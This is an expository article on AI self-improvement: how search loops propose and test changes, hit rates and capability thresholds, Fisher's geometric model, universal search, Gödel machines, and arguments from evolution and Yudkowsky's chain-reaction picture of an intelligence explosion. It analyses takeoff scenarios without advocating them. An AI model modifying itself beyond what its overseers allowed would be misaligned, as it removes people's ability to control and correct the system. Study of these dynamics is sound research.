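# Self-improvement by AI systems: search efficiency and the capability threshold for useful self-modification

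## What it means for an AI system to search for improvements to itself

Self-improvement by an AI system is a lasting change to the system's own weights, code, instructions or training that makes it perform better. The change can come from the system itself or from a procedure acting on it. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. AI systems now write and run code well enough to do much of this work, which makes two practical questions pressing: how many changes a system must try before one of them helps, and how that number depends on how capable the system already is.

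### The loop and its parts

Most attempts use the same loop. A procedure proposes a change, tests the changed version, and keeps the change only if the score went up. It then repeats the process from the better version. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is about the simplest working example. An AI agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks how well it predicts new text, and keeps or reverts the edit. The agent gets through about twelve trials an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The loop improves the small model and the code that trains it, but doesn't change the agent.

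A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many connected numerical units, that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which can write both programs and prose. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. They store what the network has learned, so changing them can alter many of its abilities at once. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces those errors. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text (pre-training), which produces a base model, and then on narrower material (post-training) to prepare the model for particular work.

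*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic that connects the model to the world. Changes to the scaffold are usually quick to make and easy to undo, while changes to the weights take more computation and have broader effects. Only lasting changes count as self-improvement, which excludes anything a model picks up in one conversation and then loses. The training process is a third, less direct target. Edits to the training code, the data or the network's design affect every model the process produces afterwards. Karpathy's agent works at this level.

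The changes proposed in this loop can be undirected or directed. An undirected change is made without information about what would help, for example by adding small random numbers to the weights or swapping two randomly chosen lines of code. A directed change is based on evidence, such as an error message, a log of failed attempts or a published result. Ordinary training is directed in this sense, since the measured error determines which way each weight moves. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly distinguishes brute-force search through all programs up to some length from a system with enough scientific competence to engineer its own replacement. Language models have moved practice towards the second. Earlier systems, as Ren and colleagues recount, had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw weights, whereas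 a model that reads and writes language starts from a much smaller set of plausible edits.

A search can propose changes at random without being random overall, because it can use good information to select among them afterwards. In biological evolution, mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, and those that aid survival tend to spread. A search can also select both before and after testing. In *Rehearse* (2026), a judge ranks the candidate changes before any of them runs, and only the most promising one gets a full training job.

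Self-improvement depends heavily on the evaluator, the test or judge that decides which changes to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement relative to an evaluator, because only the evaluator determines what counts as "better" during the search. It reports the strongest improvements with evaluators that are hard to fool, such as proof checkers, and the weakest where a model assesses itself.

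### Hit rate and the price of a trial

The hit rate, *p*, is the probability that one proposed change improves the system by at least a stated margin. If trials are independent and *p* stays constant, the expected number of trials up to and including the first success, *E*, is 1/*p*. This is because the search uses one trial and, with probability 1 − *p*, fails and starts over, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. Some searches take longer than this average. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success within 1/*p* trials is only about 63%, and a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* trials.

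If each trial takes time *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, finding an improvement takes *c*/*p* on average. At *p* = 0.1, that means ten trials, or fifty minutes at Karpathy's pace of five minutes per trial. At one in a billion, it means a billion trials, which would take about 9,500 years at the same pace on one machine. If each trial took a microsecond, a billion would take about seventeen minutes, so a very low success rate makes the search impractical only when trials are slow.

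A search with a good hit rate can still be expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so ten full-scale trials would cost billions. Testing on small models is far cheaper, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one language model ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. Removing drop-path, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points on a small problem. Removing it from a larger network on a harder problem lowered accuracy by 0.60 points.

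Current language models, proposing directed changes, have hit rates nowhere near one in a billion. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent made fifteen successive changes to a coding tool and its instructions, of which the loop accepted four (27%), and the share of test problems solved rose from 12% to 60%. The tests used only 5 to 25 problems at a time, so luck may account for part of that. Safdar and Saadeldin give a more detailed record. Their agent's first 42 experiments fall into three stages:

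| Stage | Trials | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (points) | Gain per trial (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 4 | 5.71 | 3.81 |
| Middle | 7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Late | 29 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.035 |

The hit rate fell about threefold, from 67% in the early stage to 21% in the late stage. Search efficiency, measured here as accuracy gained per trial, fell about a hundredfold. The first experiment alone added 21.4 points, which accounts for much of the drop in efficiency, but even without it the drop is about eightfold. The six late successes added about one point in total, so if a success had required a margin of a full point, the late hit rate would have been at most 1 in 29. Some of the six may not have been real improvements, because two training runs of the same design can differ slightly by chance and the agent never proposed repeating its experiments with different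 random starting values.

### From self-improvement to recursive self-improvement

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at both. He contrasts this with an optimising program applied to its own source code. The first pass might make the program 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The program runs out of improvements because the faster version finds the same optimisations as before, only sooner.

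*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a way to test whether a system benefits from revising its improver, the part that produces improvements. The experimenter runs one version in which the improver may revise itself and another in which the improver is frozen while the rest of the system keeps improving. If the first version does better, revising the improver helped. Karpathy's program would fail this test because its agent never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine might pass, since it is an agent that rewrites its own code.

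Usage of the term varies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged that AI had not reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for a combination of AI agents, people and automated tests, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The wider sense is more useful for questions about search because it depends on whether improvements make later ones easier to find, regardless of how many people take part.

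### Three thresholds

There are at least three capability thresholds for self-improvement, and a system can pass one without passing another.

The budget threshold is the capability at which a system's proposals succeed often enough for it to find improvements within its budget. With a budget of 1,000 trials, a system whose proposals succeed once in 100,000 tries has about a 1% chance of finding any improvement, while one that succeeds once in 100 tries can expect ten. The threshold corresponds to a success rate of somewhere around one in 1,000. It falls if each trial takes fewer resources, because the system can then run more trials. With a million trials, the weaker system could also expect ten improvements.

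The net-gain threshold is the capability at which repeated self-modification raises performance on average instead of lowering it. It matters mainly when the evaluator makes mistakes, because a perfect evaluator would discard every harmful change. Suppose each change either adds or subtracts one point, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. If 5% of proposals are good, then out of 1,000 proposals the loop keeps 45 good changes and 95 bad ones, for a net loss of 50 points. If 20% are good, it keeps 180 good changes and 80 bad ones, for a net gain of 100 points. The break-even point is exactly 10%. Somewhat better proposals can therefore turn decline into growth without any abrupt change inside the system. John von Neumann had a related idea about machines that build machines: below some critical size, each machine can only make a simpler one, and above it, the successors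 can be more complex. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) takes this idea as its starting point.

The compounding threshold is the point at which each gain makes later gains larger or faster by more than rising difficulty makes them smaller or slower. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 trials, and each improvement uses up some of the easy options, which cuts the success rate by 30%. If each one also makes the system's proposals 20% more likely to succeed, the success rate changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 per round, and after ten improvements the next takes about 570 trials. If the boost is 50%, the factor is 1.05 and the next takes about 61 trials. The system gets better at proposing improvements in both cases, but its progress speeds up only in the second.

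The threshold for recursive self-improvement in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) is roughly that each system must help build the next one, which must then need less work for an improvement of similar size or get a bigger improvement from the same resources. Sunehag shows why this cannot continue forever with gains of a fixed size. If an improvement takes 100 steps of work and each generation saves at least one step, the work can be reduced at most 99 times. After that, the gains must get larger or the system must receive more information from outside. Sunehag also points out that progress can speed up over calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if the people and machines doing the work multiply fast enough, so faster progress does not prove that a system has crossed the threshold.

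A system can pass one threshold and fail another. The system with 5% good proposals needs only about twenty trials to find an improvement, well past the budget threshold, yet it still gets worse over time. A system with a flawless evaluator and a hit rate of one in a billion never gets worse, but it won't improve on any modest budget. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found improvements and raised the measured score, but the process could not compound because the improved image network played no part in proposing the next change.

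### Two opposed effects of starting capability

A more capable system proposes better changes, but it also has fewer easy improvements left to find. These two effects are hard to tell apart when a system modifies itself, but each is easy to see when the other does not change.

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. These figures measure the size of the gain, not how often a proposed change succeeds, but the starting code was no easier to improve in 2026, so the difference comes from the model doing the search. In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, by contrast, the proposer stayed the same while the network improved, and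 the gain per trial collapsed.

The stock of easy gains can grow, however. The hit rate recovered from 21% to 38% after people gave the agent access to published research and permission to change the network's code, though the average success still added only 0.19 points. Changes to code rose from 5% of its proposals to 76%. Several things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the recovery. A more capable system might be able to open up new kinds of change for itself, which would offset some of the exhaustion.

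The two effects combine roughly as *p* = *r* × *k*, where *p* is the hit rate, *r* is the share of random changes that would help, and *k* is how many times as often the system's own proposals help. Suppose *r* is one in 10,000 and *k* is 100, so that *p* is 1%. A more capable successor has a *k* of 1,000. If *r* has dropped to one in 50,000, the successor's hit rate is 2% and the search has become easier. If *r* has dropped to one in 200,000, the hit rate is 0.5% and the search has become harder, even though the successor is ten times better at picking changes.

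For random changes, *k* is 1 no matter how capable the system is. A more capable system that changes itself at random therefore makes no better proposals and has fewer easy gains left to find, unless more capable systems also happen to be built so that a larger share of random changes help.

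## The mathematics of searching by random change

The share of random changes that help can be close to half, or so small that no search would ever find a helpful change. The share depends mostly on how many parts of a change must be right at once, and on whether a partly right change improves the score.

### Changes that must occur together

Suppose an improvement to a program needs four separate changes, and a random proposal gets each one right with probability 1 in 100. If the program works better only when all four are in place, a single proposal has to get all four right. The chance of that is 1/100⁴, so the search takes 100 million trials on average. But if each change helps once the earlier ones are in place, the search finds the first in about 100 trials, keeps it, and goes on to the second. All four then take about 400 trials. If the first two changes help only together, and the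 last two help only together once the first two are in place, the search needs about 10,000 trials per pair, or 20,000 in total.

The proposals are equally blind in all of these cases, but the cases differ in whether half-finished versions score better than the original. That depends partly on the evaluator. Counting how many test cases a program passes might show partial progress that a single pass-or-fail result for the whole program would not.

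Biological evolution has at least one way around the problem. Cells make occasional errors when they build proteins from genes, so an organism whose gene carries one of two necessary mutations will sometimes produce a protein with both changes. According to *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007), this occasional benefit lets the gene with one mutation spread if the complete trait is useful enough. The second mutation then has many more chances to occur in a gene that already carries the first, so the two no longer have to occur at the same time.

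### Fisher's geometric model

Most changes to a complex system improve some things and damage others. In 1930 the biologist R. A. Fisher sketched a geometric model of how often such a change is an improvement overall. The system is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each independent trait that matters. One point in the space is the optimum, and performance falls with distance from it. A random change moves the system a distance *s* in a random direction, and it helps if the system ends up closer to the optimum.

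If the system starts at distance *z* from the optimum and takes a step of length *s*, its squared distance becomes *z*² + *s*² − 2*zsc*, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. The step brings the system closer only when *c* is greater than *s*/(2*z*). When the number of dimensions *n* is large, a random step is typically almost perpendicular to the direction of the optimum, and *c* is only about 1/√*n* in size. The probability that the step helps is therefore about 1 − Φ(*s*√*n* / (2*z*)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives this approximation for more than ten dimensions.

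If a random step is one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, the formula gives the probability that it helps. In 100 dimensions this is 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31%, and in 10,000 dimensions it falls to 1 − Φ(5), or about 3 in 10 million.

Shorter steps succeed more often. In 10,000 dimensions, a step one hundredth as long as the distance to the optimum again helps 31% of the time, but each success moves the system a shorter distance. Average progress per trial is greatest at the step length where about 27% of steps help. Each trial then removes on average about 0.2/*n* of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 3.4*n* trials, or 340 in 100 dimensions and 34,000 in 10,000. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. This is much slower growth than for coordinated changes, where each additional change multiplied the number of trials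 by 100. These figures assume an error-free evaluator, a single smooth hill, and steps that shrink as the system approaches the top.

The number of trials grows in proportion to *n*, which counts only the independent directions that affect performance. Large language models have billions of weights, and the number of trials would be enormous if every weight counted as a separate dimension. But if the score depends on just 100 combinations of the weights, movement in all the other directions does no harm, and halving the distance still takes about 340 trials. Most of a random step's length is in directions that don't matter, so the step must be long overall to move the system far enough in the 100 that do, and the score has to stay flat in the others over that whole length. Experiments on the weights of trained networks can test whether they are like this by measuring the hit rate.

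Biologists have found that effective dimension can be much lower than the number of traits suggests. Yıldırım and James (2026) explain in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* that a mutation may affect many traits and still have a low effective dimension if its effects are correlated or confined to one module of the organism. They compared genes in mice, fruit flies and yeast, using features such as a gene's activity and its number of interactions as signs of how many traits it influences. Fisher's model fitted the differences between genes better than the differences between species. So the complexity of the part of the organism that a mutation alters seems to predict its effects better than the complexity of the whole organism does.

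The model also accounts for hit rates that fall as a system improves. Suppose every step in a 100-dimensional space has the same length, a tenth of the initial distance to the optimum. The hit rate starts at 31%, then falls to 16% when the system has covered half the distance and to about 2% when it has covered three quarters. With an eighth of the distance left, it is below 1 in 10,000. Once the optimum is less than half a step away, no step of that length can help.

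Experiments on viruses show the same decline. Tenaillon reports that up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in virus strains with very low fitness, while researchers detected none in strains with high fitness. In simulations with 25 dimensions, Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, found that populations approached the optimum through a few large improvements and many small ones, and that the average improvement shrank as they got closer.

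A system may be close to the optimum in one respect and far from it in another. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies Fisher's model to each module of an organism separately, so the share of mutations that help depends on how well that module already performs. Similarly, in an AI system with excellent weights and a clumsy scaffold, random changes might rarely improve the weights but often improve the scaffold.

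### Gains from selection alone

Random changes can be worth trying even if they do no good on average. Suppose their effects are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5 points. The expected gain from one change picked blindly is zero, but it is about 7.7 points for the best of 10, 12.5 for the best of 100, and 16.2 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before. An agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests versions of itself and favours the better ones, could therefore improve even if its average edit didn't help.

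The average does matter when it is far enough below zero. If random changes lower the score by 10 points on average, with the same spread of 5, the best of 10 is still expected to be 2.3 points worse than the original, while the best of 100 should be about 2.5 points better. A researcher who tried only ten changes would usually see no improvement and conclude that random changes never help, although about one in 44 does.

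In the standard version of Fisher's model, the average mutation is equally harmful at any distance from the optimum, but Tenaillon notes that the effects of mutations vary more farther away from it. A poor system therefore has more to gain from selection than a good one.

All of this assumes that the evaluator measures each change exactly. Real tests have random error. If a system solves about half of the problems it meets, its score on a fresh set of 100 will typically be off by about 5 points, and its score on a set of six by about 20. The version with the highest score is then partly the best and partly the luckiest. With true effects that have a spread of 5 points, the expected results for the best of 10 are:

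| Typical error in the score (points) | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 1.9 |

When a test is used to pick the best of several changes, more noise in the test makes the chosen change's apparent gain larger and its true gain smaller. On average, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real equals *v*²/(*v*² + *e*²), where *v* is the spread of the true effects and *e* is the test's typical error. Even if none of 10 changes had any effect, a typical error of 5 points would make the best one look 7.7 points better on average.

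Testing each candidate repeatedly reduces the error but leaves fewer tests for new candidates. With 100 tests and an error of 20 points per test, testing 100 candidates once each gives a true gain of about 3.0 points, while testing 10 candidates ten times each gives about 4.8. With an error of 5 points per test, testing 100 candidates once each gives the larger gain, 8.9 points compared with 7.3.

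Evolution has a similar difficulty with small improvements. Fisher concluded from his model that adaptation proceeds by small mutations, because they are the most likely to help. As Orr recounts, the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that a mutation with a small advantage is often lost by chance before it can spread. Beneficial mutations of intermediate size contribute most, because they arise often enough and are large enough to survive. The same trade-off applies to the size of changes in a search with a noisy evaluator.

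### No free lunch

In Fisher's model, points close to each other have similar scores, so a good position is a sensible place to search from. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that without some such regularity, no search method is better than any other. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores after testing the same number of distinct points. A method that moves towards better scores does no better on this average than one that moves towards worse scores or one that searches at random.

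If every assignment of scores to programs is equally likely, no rule for choosing which untried program to test next does better on average than any other, however many programs there are. Suppose there are three versions of a program, each of which either works or fails, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If the first version fails, four combinations remain. The second version works in two of them and the third works in two, so knowing that the first failed doesn't help in choosing which to try next.

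The theorems don't rule out successful search in practice or general self-improvement. In most of the problems they average over, knowing one version's score doesn't help you predict the score of a nearly identical one. Real software is more regular. Renaming a variable throughout a program normally doesn't change its behavior, and two programs that share most of their code tend to share many of their abilities. The theorems also count tests but ignore how long each one takes, so they place no limit on gains from running the same search faster.

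The no free lunch theorems rule out an advantage that holds for every problem. A method that beats random search on one class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest. Wolpert and Macready add that a problem's structure helps only if the algorithm reflects that particular structure. Researchers have spent decades developing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. These methods suit the cases researchers care about, but they aren't guaranteed to suit other problems.

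In self-improvement, *k*, the factor by which a system's own proposals beat random ones, therefore depends on the problem as well as the system. No system's choices beat chance when averaged over all conceivable problems. A language model can have a *k* far above 1 on real code because its training data came from the same world as the code it edits.

### Universal search and its constant factor

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, without any knowledge of how to solve it. The search runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter programs more time, so each additional bit of length halves a program's share. It stops when some program produces a solution that passes the check. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) states the theorem that the search's running time is optimal up to a constant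 factor and an added term that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

The difficulty with universal search is the size of the constant. If the best program for the task is ℓ bits long and takes time *T*, the search takes up to about 2^ℓ × *T*. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) starts from this bound. For a 20-bit program that runs in one second, the bound is about 12 days. For a 50-bit program with the same running time, which is only as long as about six characters of ordinary text, it is about 36 million years.

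Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that such constants have to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove deep theorems, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He stresses that such a method would have to encode programs very compactly, because every wasted bit doubles the search time. Levin calls his view of the brain "just a feeling" and leaves open the formal question of whether any algorithm for these problems is so good that no other can beat it tenfold on infinitely many cases.

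Experience can shrink the constant, because a system that has solved related problems can describe a new solution more briefly by reusing parts of old ones, and the search gives more of its time to shorter descriptions. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the past data and the new solution share, so each shared bit can halve the search time. If experience supplies 30 of the 50 bits in the example above, the search takes 12 days instead of 36 million years. In the experiments in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reusing earlier solutions sped up universal search by a factor of 1,000, which corresponds to about ten shared bits.

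A modest amount of relevant knowledge exponentially reduces the computation a search needs, which is the strongest theoretical reason to expect capable systems to search better than blind ones. The result depends on having a fast, reliable check. A computer can often check a proof in seconds, but there is no comparable check for whether a change has made an AI system more capable in general. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited computation can solve problems by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

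### The Gödel machine

The searches described so far accept a change if it does well on a test. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule in 2003. His Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines*, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and a utility function that defines success. Part of the code searches for a rewrite and a proof that making this rewrite now has higher utility than continuing to search for a different one. When it finds both, it makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

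Schmidhuber argues that these rewrites are globally optimal. An ordinary search can get stuck on a version that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. Before the Gödel machine accepts a change, it has to prove that it would not do better by waiting for another one. The guarantee depends on the axioms and covers only improvements whose usefulness the machine can prove.

That restriction excludes much of what developers do to AI systems. A proof can show that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. It is much less clear what axioms would let a machine prove that a particular change to a billion weights will make its answers more helpful. Finding proofs can also take a long time, because the search is only asymptotically optimal and its constant factor can be very large. A Gödel machine with sound axioms is therefore safe from the gradual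 decline that a faulty evaluator can cause, but it might not change its original code within any practical length of time. The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its own code, but it uses tests instead of proofs.

### Wang's model of recursive search

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) asks how fast a search could be if it improved the searcher along the way. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. A proposed program replaces the current one if it has a better score, and then makes the next proposal. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target, so a program can score well because it is good at finding good programs, whatever else it does.

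One of Wang's examples has four programs. The third proposes each of the four with equal probability, so it needs four steps on average to find the target directly. The second proposes the target 75% of the time and needs only 4/3 steps. If the search starts with the third program and switches to the second whenever the third proposes it, the expected number of steps drops from 4 to 8/3, only because the search sometimes finds a better searcher before it finds the target.

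Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, a little over a million. The starting program proposed every program with equal probability, and each of the others proposed only from a random selection of 10 to 100. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the set added a roughly constant number of steps. With blind sampling, it would have doubled the expected number of steps. All 100 runs on one set of 2²⁰ programs reached the target.

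The search is fast because it uses a score that Wang computed in advance. Computing that score took longer than checking every program in the set to find the target. Singling out one program among 2²⁰ takes 20 yes-or-no answers, and nearly every comparison of scores can provide one because the score already reflects the distance to the target. The model also has no memory of earlier attempts, and it covers only a finite set of programs whose behaviour never changes. Wang leaves noisy, biased and inconsistent scores to future work.

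In Wang's model, every accepted change brings what Sunehag calls "recursive gain", because the score guarantees that the new program needs fewer steps to reach the target. A real system would have to estimate whether a new version is a better improver. The only direct way to find out is to let the new version try to make improvements, which takes much more computation than testing it on ordinary tasks.

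### The argument from biological evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence from undirected mutations. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers could produce human intelligence by running an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. The second version bears directly on blind search, and its weak point is the amount of computation the search would require.

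Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They took 10¹⁹ living insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

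An engineer could avoid much of the work that evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, much of its selection was for other traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A designed search could use simple artificial environments and select for reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce their estimate of the computing power required to somewhere between 10⁶ operations per second, which any phone can exceed, and 10³⁹. The example of evolution therefore shows that undirected variation with selection can produce intelligence, but it is almost no help in judging whether anyone could get enough computing power to repeat the process.

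There is also a problem with using Earth as evidence of how easily evolution produces intelligence. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. We therefore have no simple way to tell from our own existence which case is true.

How serious this is depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so this assumption makes that hypothesis overwhelmingly likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you reason as if you were a random member of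 all observers. Every observer's planet has produced intelligence, so the fact that ours did is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The evidence has to come from features of Earth's history that observers would not necessarily find.

Complex behaviour evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches. This suggests that evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems did not take extraordinary luck. Evolving the nervous system itself may have, and the step from clever animals to human intelligence may have been harder.

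The timing gives a further clue. Suppose someone has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. The hard locks will all seem to have taken about equally long, even if one would normally take a million years, and a similar amount of time will be left at the end. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the planet probably has a little over a billion habitable years left. That remaining time is consistent with a handful of hard steps, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. With seven such steps, about 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With 100, fewer than one in a billion would have.

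The model also implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Human evolution over that period therefore probably did not depend on a long series of improbable coincidences. It is much easier to explain if most of the changes were useful on their own, as in the search that needs 400 trials rather than 100 million.

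## Theories of a threshold for self-improvement

Theorists have argued since the 1940s that self-improvement takes off once a system passes a threshold. Early writers described the threshold as a level of complexity or intelligence, while recent models define it as a balance between two rates, which a system can reach at many levels of intelligence.

### Von Neumann, Good and Minsky

Von Neumann arrived at the idea of a critical size for machines that build machines by contrasting a lathe, which makes things much simpler than itself, with animals, whose offspring are as complex as they are. Above this size, he wrote, the process "can become explosive" if properly arranged. By size he meant "complication", which depends on how difficult a machine's tasks are, not how intricate its parts look. Zhang and colleagues note that he never defined complication exactly.

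Von Neumann designed a machine that passes the threshold. It carries a tape that describes the rest of the machine. One part, the constructor, builds whatever a tape describes, and another part copies the tape without interpreting it. A controller has the tape copied and a new machine built from it, then attaches the copy to the new machine. Because the tape is copied directly, it doesn't need to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

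This design also lets a machine benefit from random changes. Later generations inherit any error on the tape. If the error damages the instructions for the constructor, the copier or the controller, the offspring usually can't reproduce. If it alters the instructions for some additional part, the offspring may gain a new ability and pass it on, so selection can work as it does in biology. A machine above von Neumann's threshold can therefore improve through random changes, but the hit rate could still be far too low for any practical search.

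Good's threshold is much higher. His "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so it could design better machines than people can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument implicitly assumes this process can repeat. A machine that outdoes human designers might still take a very long time to find a design better than its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the idea that full automation of AI research would be enough. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated research can slow down just as human research can.

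Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Yampolskiy quotes him as adding that it was hard to say how close that threshold was. Minsky didn't explain how to recognise a genuine capacity. It must mean more than finding an occasional improvement, since the self-optimising program described earlier could do that.

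### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

A nuclear reactor has a sharp threshold even though its parts change only gradually. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *m* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction shrinks to about 1/400 of its size if *m* is 0.9994 and grows about 400-fold if *m* is 1.0006. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, from layers of uranium and graphite, and Fermi calculated that *m* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

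Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In self-improvement, *m* is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If *m* is below 1, the total improvement, including the first, is limited to 1/(1 − *m*) times the first. That is twice the first improvement when *m* is 0.5 and ten times when *m* is 0.9. If *m* stays above 1, the total keeps growing. The comparison is loose because a reactor repeats the same event, whereas a system has to invent a different improvement each time. For an AI, *m* could only be a rough average.

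The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, which slowed the reaction enough that it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that with the same *m* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. He expects an AI that rewrites its own software to have short rounds too, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

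Yudkowsky expects a large *m* mainly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, and the brains and tools of human ancestors seem to have improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If a designer of constant ability makes steady progress, a designer whose ability grows with each improvement should make accelerating progress. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system to either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range in between.

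The argument relies on a single lineage. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so evolution may have needed increasing effort to keep up its pace. He replies that this is still compatible with constant returns to effort. But the fossil record covers only the evolution of intelligence up to the human level, and improvements beyond that could be harder to find.

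Yudkowsky considers Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient for takeoff but far more than necessary. Natural selection produced humans without understanding anything, although by a simple estimate this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. He thinks many fast copies of an AI as able as von Neumann would be enough, if takeoff is possible at all. He places the threshold somewhere between natural selection and these copies. The threshold therefore depends partly on the number of trials, since more trials can make up for less intelligence.

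He also considers a less favourable case. A mouse would have trouble doing better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI design is like that, then until a system can do real computer science, it gets almost no benefit from its intelligence and human researchers have to do nearly all the work.

### Insight and blind variation

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution seldom produces anything so general. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would give them almost no advantage, so selection never produces it.

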